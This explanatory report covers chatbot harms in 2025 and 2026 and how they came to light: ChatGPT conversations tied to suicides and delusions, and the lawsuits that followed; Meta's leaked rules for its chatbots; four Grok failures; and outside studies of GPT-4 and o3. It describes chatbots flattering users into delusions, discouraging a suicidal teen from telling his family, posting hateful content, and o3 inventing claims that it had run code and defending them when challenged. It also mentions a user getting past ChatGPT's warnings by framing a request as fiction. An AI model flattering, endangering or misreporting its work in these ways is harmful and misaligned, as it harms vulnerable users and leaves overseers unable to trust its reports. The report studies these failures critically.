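The New York Times published its first investigation in June 2025. As Georgetown Law summarises it, ChatGPT told one man to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. It also told him he could fly if he believed hard enough. Another man, who had bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, fell in love with a character in the chatbot and died after charging at police with a knife. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce harmful behaviour.

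The public had therefore waited about three months from the emails to Altman, or about five years from the argument over Replika. Counting from the emails is fairer for ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2020, but OpenAI had known since that year that unhappy people would confide in its models.

After their son's death, Matthew and Maria Raine searched his phone and learned what he had been telling ChatGPT. He had begun using it for schoolwork in 2024, and by the spring he was talking to it about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, near the end, gave him practical information about a method. The Raines sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by their lawyers, Tech Justice Law, accused ChatGPT of encouraging and assisting his death.

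OpenAI responded the same day with a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This mattered because the people in most danger tended to have the longest conversations, and a test of only a few messages would not reveal the fault.

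Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Later that month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

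The fifty people are those reporters managed to find, so the count is weak evidence of how common such crises were. It would leave out people who had no relatives reading their chats or who were too embarrassed to talk afterwards. Even when a crisis happened during a conversation, the conversation may not have caused it.

Some of the people at risk could not have raised an alarm. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself, and the estate says ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her for months. According to the complaint quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), she had never used ChatGPT and did not know that its replies to her son described her as a threat.

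### What OpenAI says in its defence

In court papers filed in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death devastating but denied responsibility for it. The company said he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service, and had said that people he turned to for help ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around its warnings by pretending to be creating a character. OpenAI added that its terms forbade him to use ChatGPT for self-harm.

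Part of OpenAI's defence is a serious argument about causation, because suicide usually has several causes and a jury would have to consider what might have happened without the chatbot. Its argument about the terms of use seems much weaker when the user was a suicidal 16-year-old. The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they may seem to, because they show that ChatGPT often recognised the danger and carried on talking. The Raines say OpenAI had technology that could end such conversations and used it to refuse requests for copyrighted material.

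The chat logs are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, because OpenAI has its own copies and could expose a family that altered or misleadingly quoted them. The logs are not enough to establish whether the replies caused a death, whether the product was legally defective, or what OpenAI's managers knew. The families' claims on those questions are so far allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

### Where the cases stood in late 2026

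On 3 February 2026 a judge combined twelve California cases, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the combination and Matthew Raine opposed it. His was the oldest case, and he may have feared that the others would slow it down. The judge paused all twelve cases until the courts assigned someone to run them, and barred new motions over access to evidence in the meantime. OpenAI's internal messages are likely to become public through such access, so the pause also delayed what the public could learn.

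Eight of the 12 consolidated cases formed the original group. Five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A separate suit by Soelberg's own estate is going ahead in federal court. In April 2026 a judge there refused to halt it in favour of the state case about his mother (Daily Journal, 2026).

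The litigation has kept growing. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose family say he had no history of mental illness. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is correct, OpenAI could not easily argue that he had earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did against the Raines.

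Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). That may be easier to prove than what caused a particular death. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one investigation. Still, attorneys general can demand documents and seek penalties, which journalists and bereaved parents cannot do alone.

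No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still learning whether they can hold OpenAI legally responsible.

### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people in the last column are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the total that Hill and Valentino-DeVries give.

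| Category | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency of this kind | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | Conversations with explicit indicators of potential planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance | Potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

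OpenAI counted users who showed signs of distress but did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT had made worse. Most of them may have been just as unwell before they used it. Among hundreds of millions of people, some will be psychotic or suicidal in any given week, and many of those will mention it to a chatbot they are using. Altman wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", but clinicians told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

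The estimates also don't cover spring 2025, when GPT-4o was at its most flattering. Heidecke's team analysed conversations from after August, when GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for the spring, so outsiders can't tell whether signs of psychosis became more common then.

### Why an ordinary test can miss a rare harm

Suppose an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran before the April update gives 10,000 people the old version and another 10,000 a new one. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07%, about 7 people in the first group will show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version is twice as risky, about 14 people in the second group will.

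This could easily be chance. If the versions were equally risky, each of the 21 cases would be as likely to fall in one group as the other. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 7, in either direction, would then happen about 19% of the time. With 100,000 people in each group, the same rates would give 70 and 140 cases, and chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million.

| People in each group | Old version | New version | Gap at least this large by chance |
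|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | About 1 in 5 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 140 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

A group of 100,000 is one in 8,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could have run a test that large, but someone would have had to count the cases. The measures OpenAI used in April would not have revealed them, since a person experiencing a delusion may well come back every day. Even if all 70 extra people had hated the new version, its average rating among 100,000 people would barely have changed.

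Counting cases is also difficult because, as OpenAI notes, even an accurate test for a rare condition can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users of the old version, it would find 63 of the 70 real cases and flag about 999 other people, for a total of 1,062. With the new version, the number of real cases doubles, but the total number of flags would rise by only 6%, to about 1,125. Chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. OpenAI would need much larger groups, a more precise classifier or clinicians to review the flagged conversations.

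An A/B test would be a poor way to detect an increase in deaths, because deaths are much rarer than signs of distress. To detect such an increase, a company has to monitor all its users and listen to families.

### What OpenAI changed

GPT-5 flattered users less and pushed back more against delusions. By late November, ChatGPT was also suggesting breaks in long sessions, and OpenAI was searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm. The company could alert parents whose children seemed to be planning to hurt themselves. It moved sensitive conversations to safer models and began testing for non-suicidal mental health emergencies before each release, in addition to its new test for emotional reliance.

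OpenAI said its October update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in real conversations by 65% to 80% from the August version, depending on the category. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that experts often differ about what makes a good reply.

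The improvement was larger in the automated tests. On difficult mental health conversations, the October model behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August model. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low.

Outside experts also thought GPT-5 was safer. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o in October and found it better at detecting mental health problems and more specific in its advice. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says its latest models were over 95% reliable in its own tests of long conversations about self-harm. It later added "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time, but called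 this a difficult, long-term challenge.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on leaked internal rules from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out for staff and contractors what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though it ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

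Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The response lag was negative because Meta changed the rules before the public heard of them. Meta could presumably have done so earlier, but most of the people who had read the rules had either approved them or had to apply them.

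The leaked rulebook records what Meta was willing to allow, so nobody has to work out, as in the Raine case, what caused a death or whether a user tricked the chatbot. But it does not show how many children had such conversations, and Meta published no estimate like OpenAI's.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the report and demanded Meta's records. Later that month, 44 attorneys general warned that they would hold Meta and other AI companies responsible for harm to children. Meta then said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them.

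In October 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The same month, California enacted a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly to take a break. State legislators had been working on the law since January, months before the Reuters report and the Raines' lawsuit. Megan Garcia had already sued Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer.

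## How Grok's public posts exposed its faults, and why the faults came back

Outsiders learned late about the worst ChatGPT conversations of 2025 because those conversations were private. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers people in public. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok under any post, and its answer appears in the thread. X users exposed four serious faults in Grok between February 2025 and January 2026. xAI dealt with each of the first three within about a day, but each time a different fault followed within months.

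### Why Grok's faults are easy to see

Someone who gets a strange reply from Grok on X can link to it, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust a screenshot. Other people can ask Grok the same question and compare answers. Almost no time passes between discovery and disclosure, because the faulty reply is already public when the first person notices it.

Few people see any particular reply, though. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 public exchanges and found that X displayed the median reply only 44 times, and that it got no likes, reposts or answers. A single odd reply usually goes unnoticed. People notice a fault when it appears in many threads at once or when someone with a large following posts about it, so X users are much better at finding common faults than rare ones.

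Researchers can also collect Grok's replies in bulk, which they can't do with ChatGPT's. *@GrokSet* (2026), one such collection, includes an exchange in which a user swore at Grok while asking about a dead animal, and Grok gave a correct scientific answer with plenty of swearing. Grok's habit of copying a user's tone was harmless there, but it mattered a great deal in July 2025.

### The instruction to ignore Musk's critics

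In February 2025 Grok went viral for rating more than half of Musk's posts as false or misleading, according to the Latin Times (2025). Someone at xAI then added a line to Grok's instructions for handling search results, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Users found the line by asking Grok for its instructions. In a conversation described by Euronews (2025), a user asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions it was following. Grok's reply named Musk as "a notable contender" and included the line. According to The Decoder (2025), a user posted the line on 23 February, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed it the same day and said the company had reversed the change once users reported it. Nobody outside xAI knows how long the line had been in Grok's instructions.

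Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", Fortune (2025) reported. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI deleted the line, and Euronews confirmed that it was gone. His explanation may well be true, but in giving it he also admitted that one new employee could change what Grok told everybody about the company's owner.

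One employee could do this because Grok gets the same system prompt in every conversation. When someone tags Grok, xAI's software combines the system prompt, the thread, any search results and the user's question into one long text, and the model writes a reply to follow it. If an engineer edits one line of the system prompt, the next reply in every thread can change without any retraining. Deleting the line is just as quick, which helps explain how xAI could fix these faults in hours.

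It is hard to predict how a line in a system prompt will affect what a model writes. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. An engineer who reads an instruction to be engaging can't know what the model will write under a neo-Nazi's post without testing it.

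### "White genocide" in answers about anything

On a Wednesday in May 2025, Grok began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, into replies about unrelated subjects. The claims were so out of place that X users noticed them almost immediately. The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and by the next day Grok seemed normal.

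xAI said an employee had got around its review process and made an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It didn't name the employee or publish the change. Grok told users that its prompt had instructed it to accept the genocide story as real and bring it up even when irrelevant, but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* rightly warns that a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own instructions. In February a user's claim about the prompt had been easy to believe because xAI confirmed it. This time there was nothing to compare Grok's account with.

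Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI blamed the same change, though a line about South Africa would be an odd cause. Without the text of the change, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had found the whole problem.

xAI promised more this time than it had in February. It said it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't alter the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems its automatic systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. These were sensible measures. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out that xAI never explained how an unauthorised person had got such extensive access, or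 why nobody at the company had noticed at first. Babuschkin had described much the same weakness three months earlier.

### The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025

Musk had been complaining that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on Friday 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. That weekend xAI added instructions to Grok's system prompt, including one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and one to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

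By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. It implied that a woman's Jewish-sounding surname explained her supposed views, and when users asked it to explain, it replied with antisemitic stereotypes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok seems to have stopped posting text by Tuesday afternoon.

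xAI published its explanation late on Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code that fed into Grok on X, and the update accidentally brought back a set of retired instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, when xAI disabled Grok's replies. xAI said it noticed the bad replies in the morning, so Grok probably stayed online for at least three hours after that.

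To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one piece of a system at a time to see what changes. It blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

In xAI's explanation, much of the fault came from the second instruction, which told Grok to match a thread's tone. If a thread was already hateful, that meant writing something hateful, and each new reply became part of the thread that Grok read next. The other two instructions gave it less reason to refuse. xAI deleted the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

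The timing fits xAI's account better than that of most early coverage, which blamed the line about political incorrectness that xAI had added at the weekend and removed on Tuesday. That line had been active for a day or two before the worst posts. It may still have contributed, because it pushes Grok in the same direction as the first retired instruction, and xAI hasn't published its experiments. Musk's first explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", covers only part of what happened, as some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

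xAI kept rewriting the prompt afterwards. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces lines added on 12 July, which told Grok never to "parrot the crap from context" and to do its own analysis instead of relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The prompt for Grok 4, a new model released that week without a safety report, also told it to reject any inappropriate posts by Grok that it came across on X. *Don't Change My View* (2025) prints that prompt. The extra line was necessary because Grok searches X for information, so its worst posts could become material for later answers.

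### What xAI's thanks to its users implied

On the Tuesday evening, xAI posted that it had acted "since being made aware of the content". In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems and update the model quickly. By Friday, xAI said it had observed the problem itself. Both accounts may be true of different people at the company, but the first suggests that users told xAI something it didn't know.

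The Grok faults of 2025 were easier to find than the rare problems that users can find and a company's tests miss, such as a reaction that affects one person in ten thousand. A single question would have revealed the February fault. In May the false claims appeared in answers about ordinary subjects, so an engineer who asked a few dozen everyday questions would very likely have seen them.

Catching the July fault before release would have taken a slightly larger test. Suppose only one reply in 200 to hostile posts went badly wrong. If xAI had first run 1,000 hostile posts through the new version, the chance of seeing at least one bad reply would have been over 99% (1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993). It could have replayed old threads from X without publishing the answers. This would have been less work than the ablations xAI ran after the failure.

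Such a test of Grok's replies would also have caught faults that a review of the prompt could miss, because it works even if nobody knows which part of the system has changed. The engineer who updated the code on 7 July may not have realised that the update would change Grok's instructions.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had set a precedent in 2016, when users of Twitter, as X was then known, got it to praise Hitler less than a day after its release. Nine years later, xAI said it had now acted to block hate speech "before Grok posts on X", which suggests that it had no adequate filter until then. Relying on users to find such problems saves xAI money, but it means the testing happens in public, where the people Grok insults can see its posts.

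### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images. A user could reply to a photograph of a stranger on X and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would often publicly post an image close to what the user had asked for, sometimes of a child.

Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* credits users with discovering this and dates the scandal to January 2026, but researchers measured it from earlier public posts. Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. The New York Times later counted 4.4 million images that Grok had posted in nine days, according to a North Carolina Department of Justice announcement that state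 attorneys general were demanding answers. At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

xAI's first response was to blame the people asking. At the start of January, X's Safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited image tools on X to paying subscribers, and by 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It also announced that it would block such requests in countries where the images were illegal, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes. So the response took about three weeks from the first posts in Bouchaud's sample, where the earlier ones had taken hours.

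The difference is probably commercial. xAI could have switched the image tools off as quickly as it had silenced Grok in July, but the tools brought in users, and xAI had advertised a "spicy mode". The Nazi posts embarrassed the company and pleased hardly anyone it wanted as a customer. Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", and that charging for the tools merely made the abuse profitable. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) also reports the reply from SpaceX Super Intelligence, as xAI is now called. The company says such images have no place in Grok, that it acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tools, and that those people should face prosecution.

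The dates make it hard to accept the claim that the company acted promptly. Users who asked for the images share the blame, but that does less to excuse the company because the misuse seems to have been foreseeable. Virginia says most major AI developers had already built their products to refuse such requests.

The problem also continued after the January fixes. Virginia says users could still make the images in Grok's separate app and on its website. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit fakes still on Grok's platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reporters also found that Grok would sexualise pictures of people even when told that those people had not consented. Fewer of these later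 images appeared in public threads on X, where other users could have seen them and complained.

Google had handled an image scandal differently two years before. In February 2024, users of its Gemini chatbot posted pictures it had made of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where history ruled that out. On 22 February, within days of the complaints spreading, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. It kept the feature off for six months, then restored it for some paying users in late August with a new image model and a ban on photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals. xAI kept selling its own image feature even though Grok's pictures exposed real people to sexual abuse, while Gemini's had been mostly offensive or silly.

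### Whether the alarms corrected xAI

The first three alarms worked very well in a narrow sense. xAI removed the instruction about Musk, the South African claims stopped, and Grok didn't go back to calling itself MechaHitler. The alarm in May also led xAI to publish its prompts, which few of its competitors did. Someone could reasonably cite all of this as evidence that public pressure corrects companies.

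But each fix dealt with the fault users had seen, and xAI kept releasing changes that it evidently hadn't tested well enough. Comparing its May 2025 promises with what happened next gives a better idea of how much it had learned.

| Promise of May 2025 | The posts of 8 July 2025 | The images of winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the system prompt | In place, but the retired instructions came in through other code | In place; the published text told Grok to "assume good intent" |
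| Review every change to the prompt | Unclear; xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update | Little help, since xAI launched the tools on purpose |
| Watch Grok's answers around the clock | Announced; the faulty update still ran for 16 hours | Unclear; millions of images appeared within days |

xAI was publishing Grok's instructions by July. Czopek (2025) noted in a fact-check that these instructions included the line about political incorrectness, so anyone could have read it over the Fourth of July weekend and objected, though that is a lot to expect of volunteers on a holiday. The retired instructions would presumably not have been in the current prompt.

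Published prompts have been more useful as evidence than as a safeguard. Virginia's lawsuit quotes the prompt's statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily imply that someone is underage, and xAI can hardly deny having written it. Publishing the prompt helps a court decide who was at fault after the images have been made, but it didn't stop Grok from making them.

The promise to monitor Grok continuously is the hardest to reconcile with what happened in July. The bad update went live at 11 p.m., and by xAI's own account nobody noticed until morning. The bad replies may have been rare during the night, but round-the-clock monitoring mainly adds coverage at night. xAI may also have had too few people. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*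 (Vergnolle, 2026). Keeping just one person on duty around the clock takes slightly more than four people working 40 hours a week. The monitoring team could have been separate, though xAI hasn't said how large it was.

Some of Grok's bad reputation comes from answering in public. A rival chatbot could have given hateful answers for 16 hours in private conversations, and far fewer people would have known. So four scandals in a year don't prove that xAI made more mistakes than other companies. But xAI still didn't test its changes properly, even after being caught repeatedly in front of millions of people.

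### What governments did and where their inquiries stand

Governments did little about the first two faults. After the July posts, Turkey blocked some access to Grok and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. On 19 September, ten weeks after the antisemitic posts, the Commission sent X questions that covered them, according to IT-Online. It fined X €120 million that December, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and withholding data from researchers.

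The images provoked a much stronger reaction. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok in January 2026, which was the quickest way to protect their citizens. Baltimore sued under its consumer protection law in March (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026), and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum if a court counts each image or each misled consumer separately. Both states' lawsuits rely heavily on the journalists' reporting that raised the alarm almost a year earlier.

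French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 in an investigation that also covered Grok's Holocaust denial, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, his companies and X's former chief executive under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The original inquiry began before the image scandal, and Musk had called it politically motivated.

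Canada is the furthest along. On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. As an official finding, this carries more weight than the allegations in the American lawsuits, but the commissioner could only recommend changes. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he considered the violation ongoing and asked for the power to force companies to comply.

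The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Its most useful question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's new functions before deploying them. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists that assessment among the company's duties. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026, the week a new EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule when it hasn't enforced the existing one, and the ten months without a decision support that view.

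Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, but by February it had concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. The law covers chatbots only if they have certain features, such as letting users interact with one another or search the web (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Ofcom could therefore pursue X for what appeared on the social network, but had much less power over xAI, which built the model.

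As well as relying on complaints, Ofcom announced that its own researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). This is police-patrol oversight, though an alarm prompted it. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, and it has not yet reached any findings on whether X broke the law. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one fault unrelated to the public reports about Grok. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. The company fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

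## What outside researchers found, and when their alarms were wrong

Outside researchers go looking for the chatbot faults that users usually find by accident. A university group can ask two versions of a model the same thousand questions and count the wrong answers, which turns a vague complaint into a measurement. Researchers search for problems as a police patrol does, but to a government they are still a fire alarm, because no authority sends them and they can't order a company to change anything. Their numbers also spread further than a user's screenshot, which is a problem when the numbers are misleading.

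### The claim that ChatGPT was getting worse

By July 2023 many regular users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since March, and some believed a rumour that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. OpenAI denied it. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove the users right. The three researchers, from Stanford and Berkeley, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of OpenAI's models, which the company offered to developers as dated copies.

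Their most striking result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. The March version answered 97.6% of 500 questions correctly, and the June version 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes the headlines that followed, some asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University found the flaw and explained it in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite", without doing any mathematics in either case. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

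Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. Their revised figures give these scores for GPT-4:

| Numbers tested | March copy | June copy |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A test with only composite numbers would have led to the opposite conclusion. On the test that mixed primes and composites, the June version did little better than chance, so something had still gone wrong.

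Chen and colleagues tested different composites from Narayanan and Kapoor, which probably explains why the March copy's 70% on composites seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 19 in 20 composites have such a factor. The March copy could probably identify easy composites but not hard ones. The June copy mostly answered without showing any reasoning. Although the researchers had told it to think step by step, its average answer was four characters long, compared with 638 in March.

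Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Fine-tuning mostly changes behaviour, so a model may still be able to do something it no longer does when asked in the old way. They concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same abilities out of GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 50 easy programming problems and counted how many of its answers ran without editing. The share fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, because the June version was worse at following the instruction to write only code and put formatting marks around it. Once the researchers removed the marks, they found that GPT-4 had become better at programming, with 70% of the June version's programs correct, up from 52%.

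Changed behaviour was still a problem for a company whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that it can hurt users as much as lost ability. Their objection also did not cover everything in the revised paper. In a further test, GPT-4 had to count "happy" numbers, which reach 1 if you keep adding up the squares of their digits, and its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The three researchers who raised the alarm were right that GPT-4 had changed a great deal without users being able to tell how. The popular claim that it had become stupider was unsupported, and James Zou, one of the three, said it was very difficult to say whether the model was getting better or worse overall.

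### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm reports a problem that doesn't exist, or describes a real problem so inaccurately that people pursue the wrong one. In 2023, the argument over whether OpenAI had secretly weakened GPT-4 drew attention away from a better-supported complaint that OpenAI changed its models in ways developers could not predict. When an alarming study is discredited, the company also has an excuse to ignore the next one.

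Checking takes time as well. If one report in twenty describes a real fault and each takes two hours to check, a company spends 40 hours for every fault it finds. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), a minor source, reports that the team behind curl, a free program for transferring data, decided to stop paying for reports of security flaws after people flooded the team with AI-written ones, some about code that did not exist.

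OpenAI has since become clearer about model changes, at least with developers. In a June 2025 comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders wrote that the company never silently changes the models it sells to developers. He made an exception for "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed whatever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT.

### The work that o3 said it had done

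On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The same day, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, based on tests of an early version. The model often wrote that it had run code to get an answer, though it had no tool for running code in those tests. In one conversation it wrote that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer.

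Transluce's staff and AI agents held hundreds of conversations with o3, and the lab used software to search the transcripts for patterns. When a user challenged o3 about an action it had falsely claimed to take, it often defended the claim by making up more details, such as saying it had made a mistake when copying out the result. OpenAI's other reasoning models also made false claims about running code more often than its ordinary GPT models did.

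This alarm was much less likely to be wrong than the one about prime numbers, because no careful statistical test was needed to show that a language model doesn't own a laptop. But Transluce had been trying to provoke such answers, so the examples it collected could not show how often o3 misled people in ordinary use.

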